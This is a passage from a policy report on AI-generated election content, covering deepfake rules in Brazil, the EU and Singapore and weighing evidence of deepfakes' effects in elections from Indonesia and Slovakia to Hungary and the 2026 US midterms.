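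| Singapore: 2024 amendment on online election advertising | Nobody may publish a realistic fake of a candidate during an election | Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election | For platforms that ignore an order, up to S$1 million; for individuals, up to S$1,000, 12 months in prison, or both |

### Brazil

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them. Under its 2024 rules, a campaign that uses AI must include a notice naming the technology, which must be "explicit, prominent and accessible", according to training material from TRE-MT, the electoral court of the state of Mato Grosso. The broad ban on deepfakes, as summarised in a judgment of the TSE (2026), covers synthetic audio or video in campaign material that creates or alters the image or voice of a "real or fictitious" person in order to favour or harm a candidacy.

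In the 2024 municipal elections, the rules gave judges a legal basis for ordering manipulated content off social networks and messaging apps. The TSE applied the ban, probably that year, when it rejected the appeal of a candidate who had used altered images and voices of international public figures that seemed to show them endorsing him. But the rules didn't bring quick help in the deepnude cases, because the courts moved slowly.

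On 2 March 2026 Brazil's electoral court tightened the rules for October's general election. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports a unanimous vote for a blackout from 72 hours before the election until 24 hours after it. During that time nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI content with the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure (O Popular, 2026). *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote* (Mann, 2026) also reports new duties for platforms. Another new rule forbids paying people to post political content on their own accounts. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression group, says several civil society organisations had suggested this rule in the public consultation, so they had more influence on the text than the Accord gave such groups over the companies' tools.

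Two cases showed how hard the deepfake ban is to apply. The first concerned "Dona Maria", an AI-generated elderly Black woman who attacks President Lula in Instagram videos. An Uber driver made the videos with Google's tools for about $4 each, and by one estimate the account reached 100 million people. He also sold a course that included how to remove the watermarks that identify such videos as AI-made. Google had signed the Accord and marks its output, so the case is a fair example of how well a voluntary measure works against a user who wants to get round it.

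The law did not settle the matter quickly either. Three parties in Lula's coalition asked the court in late April to suspend the account, and the case was still pending when Dias wrote in mid-May. One election lawyer told Dias that the illegality was "evident", but researchers at IRIS, a Brazilian internet policy institute, were less sure that an invented woman counts as a deepfake. IRIS, Artigo 19 and others warned that unclear criteria could lead to "excessive litigation against legitimate expression by individuals".

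The second case involved former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest and barred from public communication. On 25 July, an AI avatar with his face and a synthetic voice addressed his party's convention, introduced itself as a simulation, and endorsed his son Flávio for president. Lula's coalition complained, and Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign replied that an openly labelled simulation is not a deepfake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*).

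On 1 September the court found no grounds for punishment. Most of the judges held that a deepfake must be realistic and plausible (Coura, 2026, *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*). They also decided that the ban covers only electoral propaganda, and that the avatar's appearance at the convention was not propaganda (Estadão Conteúdo, 2026, *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha*). The Accord would also have been hard to apply to the avatar, because it concerns undisclosed use. In this case, a binding rule with heavy penalties therefore had much the same result as a voluntary pledge. The campaign was already two weeks old when the court explained what the ban covered.

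The best available figures on compliance come from just before the vote on 4 October. Researchers counted 554 deepfakes in 40 days of campaigning, and only 371 of the 920 items they examined, about 40 percent, had an AI label, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026). Many people were clearly ignoring the rules. The figures do not show how many deepfakes would have appeared without a ban, or how fast the courts had them removed. If the count started with the campaign on 16 August, it ended a week before the blackout began and so provides no evidence about it.

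The free-expression objection has some merit in Brazil. In both cases the president's allies asked a court to act against material that helped his opponents, and right-wing outlets called the Dona Maria lawsuit censorship. But the court did not simply give Lula's side what it wanted. On 14 August 2026, the TSE (2026) also sensibly distinguished political criticism, which expresses a judgement, from a claim that a candidate did something specific, which needs at least a minimal basis in fact.

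### The European Union

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risk that their services harm elections, and the Act lists labelling deepfakes as one way to reduce it. They must also undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data, which makes these duties closer to the coalition's Action Plan than anything in the Accord.

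Enforcement has been slow. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of risks to Romania's presidential election. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern deepfakes, but the Accord's signatories could not be fined for breaking its promises.

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin group that monitors elections, flagged 482 suspicious TikTok accounts across the German, Romanian and Polish elections of 2025, and TikTok removed 394 of them, or 82 percent. This is a small piece of evidence on platform behaviour. TikTok applied its own terms of service, so the law may not have been the reason for the removals. They also depended on a skilled watchdog finding the accounts first.

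The AI Act's labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but AI generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. A ban on "nudification" apps, which make deepnudes, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect the same day (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban puts the duty on the makers of the tools, whom the coalition's Action Plans would not have reached. It is only days old, and there is no evidence of its effect yet.

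### Singapore

Singapore's parliament passed its law in October 2024. It bans publishing realistic fake content that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not, from the day the authorities formally call an election until the polls close. The ban covers splicing and dubbing as well as AI, so it includes many of the cheapfakes that the Accord leaves out. It also applies to fakes that flatter the candidate. A candidate can ask the Returning Officer to have a clip taken down, which could happen within hours.

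The first general election under the law took place in May 2025. The best-known blocking orders of that campaign concerned Facebook posts by foreigners and were issued under different rules, so they are not evidence about deepfakes. Even an election with no deepfakes would be weak evidence that the law worked, since few people may have wanted to make one.

Critics worry about who holds the power, because the Elections Department is part of the Prime Minister's Office. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods is a discouraging precedent. It lets any minister order a correction or removal, and in its first months ministers used it mainly against opposition politicians and other government critics. The 2024 law is much narrower, because it protects only candidates, applies only during elections and does not cover opinions. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration about a clip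 also risks a fine or the loss of the seat. But if a genuine recording embarrassed a minister three days before the vote and the minister declared it fake, the Returning Officer could have it blocked that evening. If a court later found that the recording was real, people would already have voted.

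## What AI content did in the elections the coalition cited

The coalition made its strongest claim about AI in June 2024, when it told advertisers that AI content on technology platforms had "helped" Indonesia's new president, Prabowo Subianto, win. Indonesia had voted on 14 February, two days before the companies announced the Accord. Prabowo, a former general, won about 58.6 percent of the vote, against 24.9 percent for Anies Baswedan and 16.5 percent for Ganjar Pranowo. The coalition called Prabowo an "alleged human rights abuser" because soldiers under his command kidnapped democracy activists in 1997 and 1998. The army dismissed him over the kidnappings, but he has denied wrongdoing.

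### Indonesia

Prabowo's campaign openly used a generative AI tool to draw the 72-year-old ex-general as a chubby-cheeked cartoon, which it put on billboards, T-shirts and TikTok. Supporters called him *gemoy*, slang for cute. More than half of the voters were under 40, and many were too young to remember 1998.

In the AI video of Suharto, by contrast, the cloned dictator appeals for votes for the parliamentary candidates of his old party, Golkar. Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of Golkar, posted it on X, where it drew more than four million views. Golkar also backed Prabowo, who was once married to Suharto's daughter, but the video contains no appeal to vote for him. Golkar's share of the parliamentary vote rose from 12.3 percent in 2019 to 15.3 percent.

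Reports of these cases establish that the content existed and that many people saw it, but they can't show how those people would have voted without it. Prabowo's margin can't show this either, because he had other advantages. He had led the polls for months, and his running mate was the son of the popular outgoing president, Joko Widodo. To isolate the effect of the avatar, researchers would need something like a survey of the same voters before and after they saw it, or a comparison of similar districts with different exposure.

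The coalition claimed that the avatar helped Prabowo, not that it decided the election, and this is plausible but unproven. The avatar may well have won him some votes, but even if it took five percentage points from his rivals, he would still have had 53.6 percent without it and avoided a runoff.

The avatar would probably not count as deceptive under the Accord, which covers convincing fakes. Nobody could mistake the cartoon for a photograph, and the candidate himself had chosen it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* treats such open uses as much less of a problem than fake news. One example is a Californian candidate with laryngitis who told voters he was using a clone of his own voice. In Indonesia, the coalition was really objecting to a flattering makeover. Campaigns have always attempted these, and few people would want a platform to forbid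 them. A fake recording from January 2024, in which the chairman of a party backing Anies seemed to scold him, fits the Accord's definition much better.

### Pakistan and South Africa

Shortly before Pakistan's election of 8 February 2024, a video appeared to show a candidate backed by Imran Khan's party telling supporters to boycott the vote. Somebody had altered a genuine clip, apparently with AI. This is close to a textbook case of deceptive AI election content, because it misrepresented what a candidate said and could have stopped people from voting. Candidates backed by the party still won more seats than any other group, which rules out a mass boycott but not a loss of votes in particular districts.

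Khan's party also used AI to clone his voice and deliver speeches while he was in prison, including a victory speech, and disclosed that it had done so. The government suspended mobile phone service across the country on polling day, which affected far more voters than one altered clip could have reached. No rule on deepfakes would have prevented the suspension.

Much of the abuse of Pakistani women politicians around the election consisted of sexual insults, rumours and crudely edited pictures. The best-known deepnude, a fake sexual video of Azma Bukhari, the information minister of Punjab province, spread online in July 2024, and she went to court over it. The video is evidence of the abuse women in politics face, but not of an effect on the February vote five months earlier.

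In South Africa, which voted on 29 May, the AI material included false endorsements by foreign celebrities. A daughter of former president Jacob Zuma posted a fake video of Donald Trump supporting Zuma's new party, uMkhonto weSizwe (MK). In another video, the rapper Eminem seemed to back the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF). MK won 14.6 percent in its first election, while the EFF fell from 10.8 to 9.5 percent. Because the EFF lost support despite the Eminem video, MK's success is weak evidence that the Trump video won votes.

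The more serious falsehood in South Africa was MK's claim that the election was rigged, made after the electoral commission's results display failed for about two hours during the count. MK never proved the claim, which a party leader can make at a press conference without AI. The commission had partnered with Meta, Google and TikTok to get false election content reported and removed, according to Van Damme (2025), in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. X, where the fake Trump endorsement appeared, was not one of the partners.

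### Deepnudes in Brazil

The Brazilian deepnudes are the coalition's best evidence of harm from AI, because a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video is harmed regardless of who wins, even if she gains votes. After 2024, Digital Action gave more weight to this kind of harm than to changed election results.

The Partnership on AI's account describes only two women targeted with deepnudes. That is a minimum, because reporting a deepnude draws attention to it and other victims may have stayed silent. It is also hard to measure whether such attacks drive women out of politics, since a database of deepfakes doesn't include people who decide not to run.

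There is more data for Brazil's 2026 election, but little of it is specifically about women. The count of 554 deepfakes covers deepfakes in general and came from VigIA, a project of the fact-checking agency Lupa, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). More than 50 lawsuits were pending the electoral court's September ruling on what the ban meant. They concerned such things as simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

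The court also agreed with ElevenLabs on a list of "forbidden voices" belonging to candidates and election officials (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Eleições 2026* (2026)). This is a sensible way to prevent fake confessions in a cloned voice, at least on one company's service, but it doesn't prevent deepnudes, which need only a photograph. For those, prosecutors in the Federal District published guidance on how to report gender-based political violence (Jornal de Brasília's *MPDFT alerta para uso de deepfakes nas eleições* (2026)). This helps victims find the right office but doesn't speed up the office's response.

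### What the wider reviews found

Van Damme wrote her study for CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. She reviewed the research literature, interviewed practitioners and examined elections in Namibia, Ecuador, Germany and Singapore. She concluded that the "deepfake election" many people had feared did not happen, but that deepfakes, cheapfakes and algorithmic amplification together continued to erode public trust.

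Her main figures come from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, which found 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. (The study elsewhere gives the total as 251.) Generative AI was used in campaigns in 80 percent of those countries. There is no earlier count to compare this with, so it does not show how many countries saw a rise in AI content. Not all the incidents were deceptive. Of those involving national parties and candidates, 38 percent were beneficial, for example because they made campaign material more accessible. Van Damme notes that 39 of the 78 cases in the Knight institute's separate review showed no intent to deceive.

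India and the United States had 30 incidents each, together more than a quarter of the total. Madagascar and Mozambique were among the countries with the fewest. The panel's possible explanations include thinner press coverage and lower internet use, so a low count may partly mean that fewer people were looking. This matters for the coalition, which is concerned with neglected countries. The same problem affects Meta's statement that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated, because the figure excludes fakes that no fact-checker examined.

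Even a careful observer can struggle to tell AI-generated images from cheapfakes. Van Damme reports no verified deepfakes in Namibia's 2024 election, in which Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah won the presidency, and describes a picture of her collapsing at a rally as a cheapfake. The caption under the same picture calls it AI-generated. The picture was part of a campaign that used her age and sex to question her fitness for office.

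The finding on trust is weaker than the finding on numbers. It rests largely on experiments in which deepfakes made people less certain about what they saw or gave them false memories. Van Damme does not measure trust before and after an election, but she cites a survey in Namibia in which 74 percent of people expressed high trust in the election authorities. One Dutch experiment found that a deepfake of a politician was less believable on average than a cheapfake, which supports the coalition's decision not to separate falsehoods by how they were made.

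A related worry is the "liar's dividend", the advantage politicians gain when they can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts were still raising this concern before the US midterms. This is a good reason to avoid exaggerating the number of deepfakes, since every warning about them makes the excuse more believable.

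In *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*, a report from New York University's Stern business school, Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal (2024) argued that the leading technological threat was the distribution of false and hateful content on social media rather than its creation with AI. They noted that Meta had cut its elections team from more than 300 people to 60 by late 2022, though Meta replied that many other employees also worked on elections. Their position is close to the coalition's, but the report deals mostly with the United States and, because it appeared in February 2024, is a forecast rather than evidence of what happened that year.

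The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* suggests that AI content will have small effects because voters in a campaign already receive more messages than they can absorb. It says AI content could matter more where information is scarce, which is truer of some of the coalition's countries than of the United States. But even there, it says, there is no clear reason why a fake should persuade people better than authentic material.

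### Late fakes in Slovakia and Ireland

The strongest argument that AI content changed a result concerns Slovakia in 2023, where a fake recording about vote-rigging appeared two days before the election. In *Synthetic Influence*, a study from the Budapest institute Political Capital, Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) note that the last polls put Smer between 0.5 and 1.5 points ahead of Progressive Slovakia, but Smer won by almost five. They take the wider gap as a sign of the recording's impact. But exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead, so pollsters were evidently underestimating Smer even among people who had just voted, which explains at least part of the gap without any deepfake.

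Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Demény and colleagues report that her support then fell from 44 to 40 percent, though the figures appear to come from different polls and a four-point change can easily be noise. She won with 63 percent of first preferences. The deepfake confused some of her supporters, which could have changed the result in a close race.

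### Hungary in 2026

Hungary's election of 12 April 2026 is a much harder test of the claim that AI content does little, because the governing party used it on a scale unprecedented in the EU. Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, and its allies published AI videos for months. One from a pro-government group reached 28 million plays in a country with 8.1 million registered voters, though plays don't measure how many people watched. Another of the group's videos had 17 million plays, but its advertisements were documented as reaching at least 1.9 million users.

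The video that caused the most outrage shows a small girl waiting for her father, who is captured and executed in a war. Fidesz used it to suggest that the opposition party, TISZA, would send Hungarians to fight in Ukraine. The Accord had expired by then, but its definition would hardly have covered the video anyway, since the girl and her father are invented and neither is a candidate. The definition better fits a clip that Orbán's campaign chief posted in October 2025, in which TISZA's leader, Péter Magyar, seems to announce pension cuts in words that other people had spoken.

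Political Capital commissioned a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March. Seventy-three percent said they had seen political videos that they believed were made or altered with AI. Of these, 37 percent had taken such a video for real and learned the truth later. Both figures may be too low, because people who never discovered that a video was fake could not report it. Eighty-eight percent of TISZA supporters recalled seeing such videos, compared with 53 percent of Fidesz supporters, possibly for the same reason.

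Fidesz lost by 36.3 percent to 55.8. Before the vote, Demény and colleagues called the videos' impact "massive", but they were mainly describing exposure and confusion. Afterwards, Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* judged that the videos reinforced existing loyalties without winning many new voters. It cites the 90 percent of Hungarians who found such videos unacceptable, which is poor evidence because people can condemn a message that still frightens them. Better evidence is that the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, and that 62 percent rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into war. Belief in Fidesz's central message fell while its AI videos were widespread, though it might have fallen even faster without them.

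Evidence from Hungary also supports the argument about distribution. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, after Fidesz and its allies had accounted for 87 percent of spending on them in Hungary that year. Most paid political posts disappeared, and Political Capital thinks this made the online contest considerably fairer. The AI videos that got past Meta's filters reached much of their audience through paid promotion, as did more traditional falsehoods. Euronews (2026) reported that a Facebook page posing as an equestrian group paid to spread a fabricated article about a TISZA politician and reached at least 100,000 people in a week.

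### The US midterms

Michigan Public (2024) reported that the most visible AI content in many countries in 2024 was openly artificial. By 2026, American campaigns were running advertisements under their own names that contained realistic fakes of their opponents. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, made one in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say he has only seen a farm on Instagram. A spokesperson said the campaign would be "at the forefront" of such tactics (The Express Tribune, 2026).

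Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project considers this an underestimate. The total covers AI advertisements of all kinds, so it does not measure how much voters were deceived.

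There is still little sign that the advertisements decided races. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate seat in Texas, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes heavy Republican losses. In 2025 Ghazala Hashmi in Virginia and Zohran Mamdani in New York had also beaten opponents who used AI versions of them (Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025)). These results show that a deepfaked candidate can win, but the fakes may still have lost them votes, just as Prabowo may have won without any help from his avatar. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests, admittedly as speculation, that such videos mostly entertain existing supporters and bring in followers and donations.

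The tools have improved faster than the defences. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that in Brennan Center tests between February and August 2026, most popular chatbots could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. Ahmed also describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation. The stories were text, which the Accord never covered.

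Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an audit in which chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote in the US were mostly 92 to 95 percent accurate, but consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Only 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, so the damage was probably limited. The gap between languages is the kind of unequal protection the coalition had complained about since 2023, but its ten demands did not mention chatbots.
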